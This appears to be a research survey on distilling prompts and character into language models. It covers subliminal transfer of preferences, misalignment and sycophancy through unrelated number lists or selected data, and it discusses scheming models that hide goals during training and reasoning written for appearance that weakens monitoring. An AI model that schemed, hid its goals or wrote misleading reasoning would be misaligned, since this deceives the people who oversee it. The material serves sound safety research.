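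Another experiment measured the models' preferences without asking about them. A system prompt offered the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and instructed it to adopt one without revealing which. A judge then guessed the choice from the response. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona. The trained models also avoided traits opposed to the constitution, although the constitution describes only what is desirable. These results are harder to attribute to memorised phrases, since the prompts came from ordinary user conversations. However, GLM-4.5-Air was both the judge and the teacher in training, so it may be detecting its own version of each trait.

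Lambert's main conclusion is that it is easy to put a character into a model but hard to make the data match one's intentions. He also found Qwen's default personality more rigid than those of Llama and Gemma. Dhoot and colleagues had the same difficulty with newer Qwen models and a different loss, which suggests the starting model can matter as much as the training method.

### Should a model learn its character from its own text?

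Nobody has run the full Open Character Training pipeline with on-policy distillation in place of DPO and compared the two on the same tests. The results above and convenience are both reasons to try it. The teacher would correct the student token by token on text the student writes, and on-policy self-distillation has worked on models already trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, where DPO tends to generalise poorly. Another argument is that if a model already behaves well for good reasons, its own text reflects those reasons, so training on that text should preserve the connection between them and its actions.

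The same argument suggests that developers should train a trustworthy model on-policy but a suspected schemer off-policy. A scheming model behaves well in training to protect a hidden goal, so rewarding that behaviour in its own text could strengthen the goal too. Training on another model's text might teach the same behaviour without relying on the hidden goal, which might then weaken from lack of use.

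This argument is untested, and it conflates which model writes the text with which model is the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher has the same weights as the student at the start, so it has the hidden goal too, and switching to teacher-written text would not help. A separate, honest teacher might help, but it will have little to correct if the schemer's responses look just like honest ones. The advantage of off-policy text also depends on the assumption that unused goals fade. Developers would have to know which kind of model they have before they could apply the advice. One way to test the argument is to deliberately train a hidden goal into a model, then distil the same constitution into one copy using its own text and into another copy using a different model's text, with the same teacher for both.

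In on-policy training, the student's early samples affect what it learns from later, so two runs with the same setup could produce different characters by chance. Repeated runs would help measure this variation, and lower learning rates would help limit it. Most of the studies above trained each variant only once, so their results can't show how large the effect is.

Models that reason at length before answering raise a further problem, because on-policy distillation would normally train the reasoning along with the answer. This might teach a model to write reasoning for the sake of appearance, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Matching the teacher's full distribution may carry less of this risk than scoring single tokens. Leaving the reasoning out of the loss would be safer still, but it would perhaps reduce performance, and a character that appears only in final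 answers may be shallower than one that also guides the reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues switched reasoning mode off during training and in all but one of their evaluations, so even the most successful transfer of a constitution in these experiments does not settle whether to train the reasoning.

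## Experiments in which a trait passes through unrelated text

A student trained on a candid teacher's answers about history could learn candour by copying the sentences that express doubt. If the teacher instead writes only lists of numbers, with the candour prompt still in its context, the student has no such sentences to copy. A student that still became more candid would have acquired a tendency of the teacher's that did not appear in the training text. Researchers call this subliminal learning. It is a stricter test of what distillation passes on than experiments with constitutions and personas, where the student may have generalised from visible examples of the behaviour. Most of the experiments use a simpler trait than candour, such as a favourite animal.

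### Number sequences from a teacher that loves cats

Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out a version of the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of three-digit numbers.
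3. The researchers discard any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student with the same starting weights trains on the sampled text of 10,000 remaining responses, without the cat prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

Many students then choose the cat, some with an enthusiastic pun. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out that this setup is context distillation with generation prompts unrelated to the context.

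Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also used fine-tuned teachers, and students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning became misaligned. Language models that inspected the number lists could not identify the teacher's preferred animal. Transfer fell sharply when the researchers shuffled the numbers across responses, and mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models.

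### The shared-initialisation theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved that some transfer is to be expected when the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the student. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start from, and let fine-tuning move the teacher by a small amount $\Delta$. For an input $x$, let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step, with learning rate $\eta$, to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by

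$$\Delta_S\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\Delta$$

and the overlap between its movement and the teacher's is

$$\Delta^\top\Delta_S\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|J(x)\Delta\|^2\big]\ge 0$$

The overlap is nonnegative for any inputs, and it is positive if fine-tuning changed the teacher's outputs on at least one of them. If the teacher was fine-tuned with a gradient step that increased its preference for cats, the student's step also increases the student's preference for cats. The same argument works for a KL loss, with a weighting matrix between the two copies of $J$.

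The proof covers one small training step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that it doesn't guarantee that a whole training run stays aligned with the teacher's change. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer runs on a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student, which started from the same weights, learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

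During training, the student's gradient pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. Removing that small component at each step reduced accuracy to 10%, though the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before. A very weak alignment can therefore add up to a large effect over many steps.

None of this directly covers a teacher that differs from the student only by a prompt. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so $\Delta$ is zero and the theorem gives no direction for the student to move in. Training will still find some change of weights that brings the two models' outputs closer on lists of numbers, but the proof doesn't show that this change must produce a love of cats elsewhere. The argument would apply approximately if a small change of weights could imitate the prompt on every input. This would be possible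 if the prompt acted like a fixed vector added at some layer of the model, because a bias term in that layer could add the same vector.

### Prompts that act like a vector

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that many of them do, at least for favourite animals. Their teachers were prompted, and their students trained on sampled number lists. For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, which it updates from layer to layer. Blank and colleagues measured how the trait prompt $s_{\text{trait}}$ shifts these activations $h$, compared with a neutral prompt, on average over many inputs:

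$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

They measured the shift that training produced in the student in the same way, with the neutral prompt in both cases:

$$v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x)-h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

Over the first 1,000 steps, the student's shift became steadily more aligned with the teacher's. Students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher stayed at a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Four interventions tested whether these vectors cause the transfer:

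| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the teacher's vector while the prompted teacher writes the numbers | Students acquire almost none of the preference |
| Drop the prompt and add the teacher's vector while the model writes the numbers | Students acquire the preference |
| Add the student's vector to the original model | The model expresses the preference far more often |
| Reset the trained student's activations along its vector to their original values | More than half of the preference disappears |

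A vector that imitates a prompt poorly should therefore pass on little of the trait. Blank and colleagues extracted vectors for 16 animals and added each one to the original model. The more a vector could raise the model's preference for its animal, the more of that preference students tended to acquire, with a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector never made the model name the animal, and students did not acquire the preference. Students had not acquired the preference for peacocks after two passes over the data, which seemed to be an exception, but they had after ten.

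When the researchers steered a teacher with a random vector, its students also learned that vector but showed no recognisable trait. On this account, the student always absorbs part of the teacher's internal shift, and a trait appears only if that shift changes behaviour.

The account is incomplete because resetting the student's activations left some of the preference in place. The results were also less clear in Qwen models trained for ten passes. The strength of each teacher's preference for its animal might also explain the correlation. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found a similar correlation in small models with fine-tuned teachers, but could no longer detect it after controlling for that strength.

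### When the data contain the prompt but the student misses it

Hu and colleagues distinguished what the number lists contain from what students learn from them. Expected loss on sampled text is lowest for a model that matches the teacher, so no system prompt can give a lower expected loss on unfiltered lists than the one that produced them. In principle, someone could therefore recover the cat prompt from the numbers alone by searching for the system prompt that gives the lowest loss.

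To recover the original prompts from the lists, the researchers trained a string of artificial token embeddings to predict the lists, asked the model to put this "soft" prompt into words, and kept the sentences that predicted the lists best. For a Qwen model, 18 of 20 searches returned a prompt naming the right animal. The average loss on the lists was 0.516 per token with Qwen's default system prompt, 0.437 with the recovered prompts and 0.410 with the original ones.

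The searches also recovered the animal from lists written by two Llama models, although Llama students trained in the standard way barely changed their preferences. The trait did transfer to those students when 16 random tokens or emojis were added to their system prompt during both training and testing, or when training updated only the table that converts each input token into numbers. Hu and colleagues suggest that both changes make it easier for training to write something like a new system prompt into the student. A student can therefore fail to acquire a trait from sampled text even when the text contains the information.

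Students that do acquire the preference also depend on context to show it. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's usual one-line system prompt. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the same system prompt and in 13% with an empty one, compared with 9% for the original model. With a line introducing the model as ChatGPT, a student could reach 98%, but it fell to 1% when the researchers tested it with Qwen's line. Switching off the trained weights only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for cats and eagles. These students have a disposition in that they show the preference on a new topic, but changing one familiar sentence is enough to hide it.

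### Which tokens carry the trait

One early explanation was that some tokens are entangled. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts that raising a model's probability for "owl" can also raise its probability for "087", and that putting "087" in the model's prompt can make it favour owls. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026), Simon Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after excluding such tokens. They traced the effect instead to divergence tokens, positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens.

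If teachers always write their most likely token, their lists are almost identical, differing only at the divergence tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the loss suppresses most of the transfer. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, reported that they make up about 10% of the data. They also trained a student on only the 10% of tokens that a gradient-based method ranked as most influential, and it acquired as strong a preference for dogs as a student trained on all the tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports the same concentration within single responses, where five tokens accounted for about 70% of the change that a trait prompt makes to the probabilities.

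Other tokens also carry some of the signal. In each response, *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) excluded from the loss the first token where the teacher's choice differed from the original model's. A measure of transfer still rose from 1.1 with 10,000 examples to 7.1 with 60,000. With no tokens excluded, it rose from 2.0 to 8.5.

The shifts that a trait makes in these probabilities can be small, which is where sampling noise matters most and logit matching should help.

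### Sampled text, full distributions and the student's own text

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared the losses directly, with misalignment as the trait. They fine-tuned each teacher on 4,100 harmful responses from a single combination of subject and task, such as medical advice or summaries about sport. Such narrow training often makes a model misaligned much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment.

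The student started from the model that the teacher had been before this fine-tuning. It trained on 240 harmless prompts covering 29 topics, in one of three ways:

- **Sampled text.** The teacher wrote five responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1. A Gemini model removed any response that scored below 60 out of 100 for alignment or coherence, and the student trained on the tokens that remained.
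- **Full-distribution matching.** The student trained on the same filtered responses, but matched the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary with forward KL.
- **On-policy distillation.** The student wrote its own responses to the same prompts, and the teacher supplied only its log-probability for each token the student had written. The loss was reverse KL.

A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The averages below cover teachers from all twelve combinations of subject and task, tested on all twelve.

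| Model | Teacher | Sampled text | Full distribution, same text | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

The first two methods share the teacher, the prompts and the filtered text, and each used its best learning rate, so they differ only in the loss. Matching the full distribution passed on 10 to 13 points more misalignment than training on sampled text. A separate breakdown by epoch gives somewhat different Llama averages (33.5% for sampled text, 43.5% for the full distribution and 42.2% on-policy), but the gap between the first two is still 10 points.

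Limited data and filtering probably both contribute to this gap. There were at most 1,200 responses, and the filter had removed those in which the misalignment was most visible, which weakens the signal in sampled text more than the signal in the teacher's probabilities. In the opposite experiment, an aligned teacher corrected misaligned students. The researchers filtered nothing, and all three methods reduced misalignment to near the original level. Correction may also be easier, so this result does not show how much the filter contributed.

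On-policy distillation changes both the loss and the text, so the table alone cannot isolate the effect of on-policy text. In a cleaner test, Askin and colleagues kept forward KL over the full vocabulary but replaced the teacher's responses with ones the original, aligned model had written in advance. Transfer was similar. For teachers misaligned on summaries, it went from 18.6% to 19.8% with Llama and from 20.5% to 20.6% with Qwen. The source of the text made little difference once the teacher supplied full probabilities, as Piskorz and colleagues found for accuracy.

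Filtering the student's responses before each on-policy update, which many developers would regard as an obvious safeguard, had almost no effect on misalignment. The filter removed 15–20% of the responses, yet misalignment in Llama ended at 39.6% with it and 39.3% without it. The other two models also changed by less than a point. This suggests that on-policy training does more than reinforce the occasional harmful response that the student writes by itself.

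### The teacher sets the direction and the data set the amount

Distillation can take its text from one model and its probabilities from another, so Askin and colleagues varied the two separately. They took two Qwen models, one misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on sports summaries. They used each model both as a teacher and to write responses to the harmless prompts.

| Teacher misaligned on | Writer misaligned on | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
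|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

(The last four columns give the student's misalignment on each kind of test prompt.)

Changing the writer moved each figure by about 5 points at most, while changing the teacher moved some by more than 50. An aligned teacher could even repair a misaligned student using harmful text. The researchers took 800 of the harmful responses that had made a Llama model misaligned, and trained the misaligned model to match the original model's probabilities at each token. Misalignment fell from 75.3% to 3.3%. Training with these tokens as the targets had taught harmful behaviour, but here they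 only provided the positions at which the aligned teacher supplied the targets.

The amount of the trait that passed depended on the prompts used to generate the training data. With four Llama teachers that averaged 83.3%, students trained on the harmless general prompts reached 57.6% from sampled text, 67.2% on-policy and 71.5% from the full distribution. With maths problems, the rates fell to 25.6%, 24.5% and 31.8%, even though there were about six times as many responses. These were still well above the original model's 6.7%. Askin and colleagues suggest that maths gives fewer opportunities for misaligned behaviour, and so produces fewer divergence tokens. In a smaller run on 2,000 problems, students reached 21.8% by matching the teacher's probabilities along textbook solutions, which the teacher had not written.

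The maths runs are better evidence of subliminal transfer than the runs on harmless general prompts. The general prompts asked for the same four kinds of response as the tests, including advice and tutoring, and the filter let through anything that scored above 60, so mildly bad advice could pass. On such prompts, a teacher's probabilities can also favour harmful words directly. Both problems are much less likely in a worked algebra solution.

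### Hard labels, soft labels and the top few tokens

Tang and colleagues studied how much of the signal in a teacher's probabilities is hidden. They worked mainly with Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model with no instruction training, and with teachers they had fine-tuned to prefer an animal. In the hard-label experiments, students trained on the sampled tokens of filtered number lists. In the soft-label experiments, the student continued passages from a web corpus, and the loss was reverse KL to the teacher over the whole vocabulary. The researchers screened both the passages and the continuations for the animal and words associated with it.

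Both routes passed on the preference, but soft labels did so more consistently and in fewer steps. A few hundred passages, reused many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did. This comparison of the two routes is less controlled than the one by Askin and colleagues because the text changed along with the loss.

They then used forward KL on only the teacher's *K* most likely tokens at each position. A preference for bears transferred most strongly when *K* was between 5 and 30, and less strongly with the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. This may be because they did not rescale the probabilities they kept. Without rescaling, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's kept probabilities divided by their total. If the top ten tokens hold 70% of the probability, the student learns to make each of them about 1.4 times as likely as the teacher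 does. Any animal word in the top ten gets the same boost. The teacher placed words related to its animal there fairly often, more than a hundred times as often as the original model did.

Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss drastically reduced transfer at *K* = 10, though some remained when teacher and student shared a base model. Signs of bears appeared in the target logits but not in the text, so a developer who matches logits and checks only the text would miss the main route of transfer.

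The remaining transfer may have passed through related words. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) also excluded a trait's own token from the loss and still found transfer. The tokens whose output vectors most resembled the excluded token's tended to gain the most. Random tokens of similar frequency transmitted nothing.

For hard labels, the signal can be as simple as number frequencies. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then replaced every number in lists from an unbiased model with a random draw at those frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in one-billion-parameter OLMo models. The Pythia result conflicts with the earlier shuffling experiments, in which transfer depended on order and context. The larger models in those experiments may store more of the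 signal in sequences.

The strength of the teacher's preference did not fully determine how much of it the students acquired. When the documents used to fine-tune the teacher stated the preference in their opening lines instead of at the end, the teacher became about as biased, but its students acquired much less of the bias. Stating the preference in the first person made the teacher more biased but its students less biased.

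### Disputes over initialisation and optimisers

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights for a trait to transfer. In its account, the teacher maps its bias to number patterns much as a random network would, and only a student with the same internal structure can recover the bias from those patterns. Blank and colleagues similarly explain that transfer between different models usually fails because a vector's side effects on numbers differ from model to model.

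Tang and colleagues found that a trait can transfer between a teacher and a student that don't share weights. They trained many students under different settings and counted the runs in which a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The last column gives the median rise among those runs.

| Teacher and student (hard labels) | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
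|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |

Shared weights are therefore unnecessary but make a large difference to transfer through sampled numbers. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a sufficient condition. With soft labels, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage, and the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This fits with the targets including the animal words, which any student with a compatible vocabulary can learn. When the researchers removed those words, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one.

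The other dispute is about how the student trains. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for every weight, while adaptive optimisers such as Adam scale the step for each weight separately. Blank and colleagues found that plain SGD did not pass on the preference, and traced this to a few weights with very large gradients that drowned out the small consistent signal. They also found no transfer in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. Nief and colleagues also saw transfer disappear when they trained all the weights. When they trained an adapter, transfer rose and then fell as they increased its rank, which controls how complex a change it can make.

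Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in Pythia-160M with plain SGD at a much higher learning rate, and also when training all the weights, so transfer does not strictly require an adaptive optimiser or an adapter. But their models were far smaller and their teachers were fine-tuned, so their results do not contradict the failures in larger models with prompted teachers. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce another group's success with SGD. When someone distils a prompt by training on sampled text, whether a hidden tendency passes to the student may depend on settings that look like routine engineering.

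### Emerald or green

A student that learns to love cats from its teacher may also change in other ways. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one trait affects others. A system prompt gave each teacher one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals, and the teacher then produced numbers, code or other unrelated text. After training the student on this text, Zhao and Zhong computed how much its log-probability had risen for each of the 30 possible answers. They did this for 30 combinations of model, trait family, text and loss, using 900 teachers in all.

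In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a student of a teacher that preferred emerald could shift further towards green than towards emerald. The teacher's answer still gained the most in about 25% of cases, which is a clear sign of transfer because, with 30 possible answers, this would happen by chance only 3% of the time. In all 30 conditions, answers from the same group as the teacher's, such as other reds if the teacher's answer was a red, gained more on average than answers from other groups.

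In the clearest example, the teacher's trait was a preference for vermilion. In the first 50 steps, the student became more likely to answer red, scarlet, crimson or vermilion, by similar amounts. By the end, red had gained 10.9 nats (units of natural logarithm), scarlet 6.2 and vermilion 0.2. The student had first learned to favor reds in general, then settled on the most familiar one.

The effect of adding the prompt's vector to the original model predicted this pattern of gains, which supports Blank and colleagues' account. When students matched the teacher's distribution over the first number instead of training on sampled lists, the correlation between predicted and actual gains rose from 0.46 to 0.76 for cities and from 0.48 to 0.61 for animals, but hardly changed for colours. This is one of the few comparisons of losses with prompted teachers. It suggests that logit matching follows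 the prompt's internal effect more closely than training on samples does, but it does not show that more of the trait passes.

Results were less even when prompts contained two preferences. Zhao and Zhong told teachers that they loved two colours, then compared pairs of colours whose vectors pointed in similar directions with pairs whose vectors pointed in opposing directions. Relative to a control, one colour gained and the other lost in 22% of the similar pairs and 58% of the opposed pairs.

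### From favourite animals to character

| Study | Source of the teacher's trait | Trait | What the student learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Prompt, in the main experiments | Favourite animals | Sampled text |
| Nief and colleagues | Prompt | Favourite animals, trees and bands | Sampled text |
| Hu and colleagues | Prompt, in the main experiments | Favourite animals | Sampled text |
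| Zhao and Zhong | Prompt | Favourite colours, cities, animals and trees | Sampled text, or probabilities for the first item |
| Weckbecker and colleagues | Fine-tuning and prompt together | Favourite animals | Sampled text |
| Askin and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Misalignment | Sampled text, full probabilities, or teacher's scores on student text |
| Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Favourite animals, trees and colours | Sampled text, or probabilities on student text |

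The best comparison of losses used fine-tuned teachers, while the experiments closest to context distillation mostly trained on sampled text. Training on full probabilities should also work better with prompted teachers, to the extent that its advantage comes from avoiding sampling noise and filtering, since neither depends on how the teacher acquired its trait. It is less certain that the student can then express the trait elsewhere, because a prompted teacher, unlike a fine-tuned one, doesn't prove that any set of weights can do so without the prompt.

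A favourite animal is also a very small part of character, usually tested with a direct question that has a one-word answer. Blank and colleagues tested slightly broader traits by steering teachers towards manners such as speaking like a pirate, writing like Shakespeare or being concise. Manners that the teacher expressed strongly passed through number lists, while weakly expressed ones such as baby talk did not.

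Hu and colleagues studied sycophancy, a trait that developers worry about more. They used a small OLMo model to score 740,000 existing pairs of chosen and rejected responses by how much a sycophantic system prompt increased its preference for the chosen one. They then trained five different models with DPO on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs, which look unrelated to sycophancy. All five became more inclined to change factual answers to suit the user. The prompted model wrote none of the text, and four of the five students did not share its weights. Selecting pairs with a misalignment prompt had a similar effect. However, selecting among real responses can pick up subtle differences in tone and content that lists of numbers do not have.

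Following a constitution requires more than a shift in one direction. The candour prompt tells the model to express doubt when it is unsure, but a fixed vector that made every answer more doubtful would also add doubt when the model is sure. A student might still learn to express doubt only when unsure, because later layers can make a vector's effect depend on the question, but favourite-animal tests cannot show whether it has. Dhoot and colleagues observed a cruder shift in the larger of their Gemma students, which turned down bets that its constitution favoured.

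## Experiments on which prompts to generate from and which samples to keep

The loss compares the student and teacher only on responses to the training prompts, so the choice of prompts limits what the student can learn about the teacher. Filtering the responses also changes what the student learns.

### What each source of prompts can reveal

| Source of prompts | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
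|---|---|---|
| Corpus text, as in the original Anthropic method | How the context changes predictions across many subjects and formats | How the teacher answers requests, unless the corpus contains conversations |
| Real user prompts | The teacher's behaviour in the proportions that users will meet | Rules that rarely apply |
| Questions that a model writes from the context | Facts and instructions from every part of the context | Requests on which the context has no bearing |
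| Prompts aimed at the target trait | Many examples of the trait | Where the trait should stop |
| Unrelated prompts | Changes that the context makes to almost every response | Behaviour that depends on the subject |

Suppose a system prompt tells an assistant to answer questions about medicine doses with the range on the label and a suggestion to ask a pharmacist. If this rule applies to 1 in 200 ordinary requests, a random sample of 1,000 requests will include about 5 such questions, with a 12% chance of including two or fewer. The trainer would need about 20,000 requests to get 100 such questions.

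If the student never followed the rule, and this added 10 nats of divergence to each response about doses, the average loss over all responses would rise by only 0.05 nats. The trainer could instead write 500 questions about doses, which gives the student 100 times as many examples. But if the other 500 prompts are nothing like the dose questions, the student could learn to mention a pharmacist whenever a number and a substance appear together. Including questions about fertiliser, or about an overdose in a novel, would teach it when the rule doesn't apply.

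### A few prompts can be enough for reasoning

In experiments on reasoning tasks, the number of prompts seems to matter little. In *Beyond Prompt Count*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts while training students on their own responses with reverse KL, estimated from the sampled token. In one teacher-student pair, the teacher was a copy of the 4-billion-parameter student with extra reinforcement learning on maths. Training on thousands of fresh responses to a single maths problem raised the student's average score on competition maths from 15.5% to 44.7%. With the same total number of responses spread over 3,840 problems, the student reached 46.8%. In a pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models, training on four problems from the DAPO collection gave the same score (32.55%) as training on 3,840 from the DeepMath collection.

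Fu, He and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* that a few problems can be enough because the student learns from every point in a response at which the teacher supplies probabilities, and even one problem can lead to many different points. They sorted the points that a student reached when training on a full set of 17,000 maths problems into 200 clusters, based on the teacher's internal activations. Responses to a single problem reached 71.5% of the clusters. Responses to 16 problems on different topics reached 98.9%, and training on those 16 problems gave the same accuracy as training on the full set. Sixteen problems of one kind reached fewer clusters and produced a weaker student.

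Training on a single problem improved the student, but less than training on the full set did. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the student's score rose from 59.1% to 68.5% after 300 steps on one problem, and to 69.8% after 300 steps on all of them. After 1,000 steps, the scores were 68.4% and 72.1%. Wang and colleagues used the same student, teacher and problem collection, but chose a different single problem, used harder tests and trained for 100 steps. Training on their single problem gave 58% of the improvement from the full collection.

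Training on some prompts made the model worse. The same 4-billion-parameter model scored 53.3% on coding tests before learning from a teacher with extra training on code. Wang and colleagues report results from training it on each of five coding problems alone. Four of the problems raised its score, to as much as 61.4%, and one lowered it to 50.0%. Training that weakened model further on 48 problems raised its score to 63.2%. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, training on 48 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, gave a maths score of 31.1%, while 48 DeepMath problems gave 42.8%. Most of the difference remained when the researchers trained longer on the GSM8K problems to match the number of tokens.

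Which prompts work best also depends on the teacher. The next comparison kept the student and both sets of 48 prompts fixed and changed only the teacher:

| Teacher's extra training | Maths prompts | Code prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 46.5% | 30.9% |
| Code | 24.8% | 34.1% |

(Scores on maths tests. The student started at 15.5%.)

With the code-trained teacher, code prompts were better even for learning maths. The reversal held across five combinations of prompt selection and training seed when Wang and colleagues averaged results from four kinds of test. A likely reason is that code prompts lead to text that this teacher corrects more.

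Choosing prompts carefully within a collection did not help much. For the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, Wang and colleagues compared uniform random selection with seven alternatives, such as choosing the hardest problems or those on which teacher and student disagreed most. Random selection had the highest average over four kinds of test, both with 8 prompts (37.65%) and with 48 (37.63%). The alternatives scored between 36.5% and 37.5%, and some took many hours of GPU time. Other methods led in two more pairs, but by too little to make random selection a poor choice. Removing the weak GSM8K problems from a mixed collection before sampling made no consistent difference either. As few as four good problems among 44 weak ones raised the maths score from 33.9% to 40.0%, and those four alone did just as well.

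None of these teachers relied on a prompt, and most of the tasks involved long reasoning. A teacher with better reasoning habits can show them at thousands of points in almost any solution, so a few prompts reveal most of what a student can learn from it. The same may be true of an instruction to be concise. It is not true of the rule about doses, because 16 random requests have a 92% chance of including no question about doses. Random selection works when the collection already contains plenty of suitable prompts, but it can't supply missing ones. Selecting the requests where the system prompt changes the model's responses most could work better for a rare rule, but these experiments did not test that with a prompted teacher.

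In one comparison, which is closer to the usual purpose of a system prompt, a student trained on 48 instruction-following prompts improved from 30.4% to 42.6% on IFBench, a test of following instructions. But it fell from 83.7% to 78.4% on IFEval, another test of the same ability, although its teacher scored 86.0%. Its tool-use score also fell, by 10.7 points, although its teacher was better at that too. Training on prompts aimed at one behaviour can therefore move a student away from its teacher on a closely related one.

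Prompts unrelated to the task can also work. Fu and colleagues replaced the maths problems with about 193,000 queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. By an automatic count, only 0.17% of the queries concerned maths. Students reached the same maths score as with real problems and needed only a third to a half as many tokens. Even an empty user message worked if the template opened the model's reasoning section. When the template also closed that section immediately, the student wrote short replies that were useless for training. Prompts worked here if they started the student reasoning, whatever their subject. The choice of prompts probably matters more for contexts that depend on the subject. It also controlled how much misalignment passed to students in experiments by Askin and colleagues.

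### Questions that a model writes from a document

Choosing prompts is a different problem when the context is a document, because the developer knows what the student must learn but not what users will ask. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of turning a long document into training prompts. A language model stores vectors for each token it reads, which it can use later. A cartridge is a small set of such vectors, trained to replace the document while the model's weights stay fixed. The student is the model with the cartridge, and the teacher is the same model with part of the document in its prompt.

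The simplest approach trains the cartridge to predict the document's own text. It learned to do so almost perfectly but handled other requests about the document poorly, which is the difference between surface output and a more general ability in an especially clear form. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore generated conversations instead:

1. Take a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens from the document.
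2. Pick an instruction at random from five general types, which ask for a question, a summary, a restructuring of the information, a practical use or something creative.
3. Give the passage and the instruction to the model, which writes a user's message.
4. Give the passage and the message, but not the instruction, to another copy of the model, which replies.
5. Train the cartridge with forward KL to match the teacher's probabilities throughout the conversation.

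One experiment compared the five types against a single instruction to ask a question or make a request. Another compared forward KL with training on the sampled text of the same conversations.

| Test | One instruction → five types | Sampled text → forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Translating from Kalamang, using a textbook | 24.1 → 32.0 | 24.9 → 33.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions about patient records | 45.8 → 51.3 | 47.6 → 51.3 |

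(Character overlap with reference translations in the first row and percentage accuracy in the second. Other figures in the paper differ slightly.)

Changing the prompts helped about as much as changing the loss. On a third test, which mostly asks for facts from scientific papers, the five prompt types brought no benefit. This fits the idea that prompts need to require similar thinking to later use. With a Kalamang grammar book, for example, requests to restructure or apply the material show the student more of what the teacher can do with it than plain questions, which show what the teacher would say about the language. Eyuboglu and colleagues add that more conversations might close the gap between the losses, since scores were still rising with further training. If they did, that would be consistent with sampling noise causing the gap.

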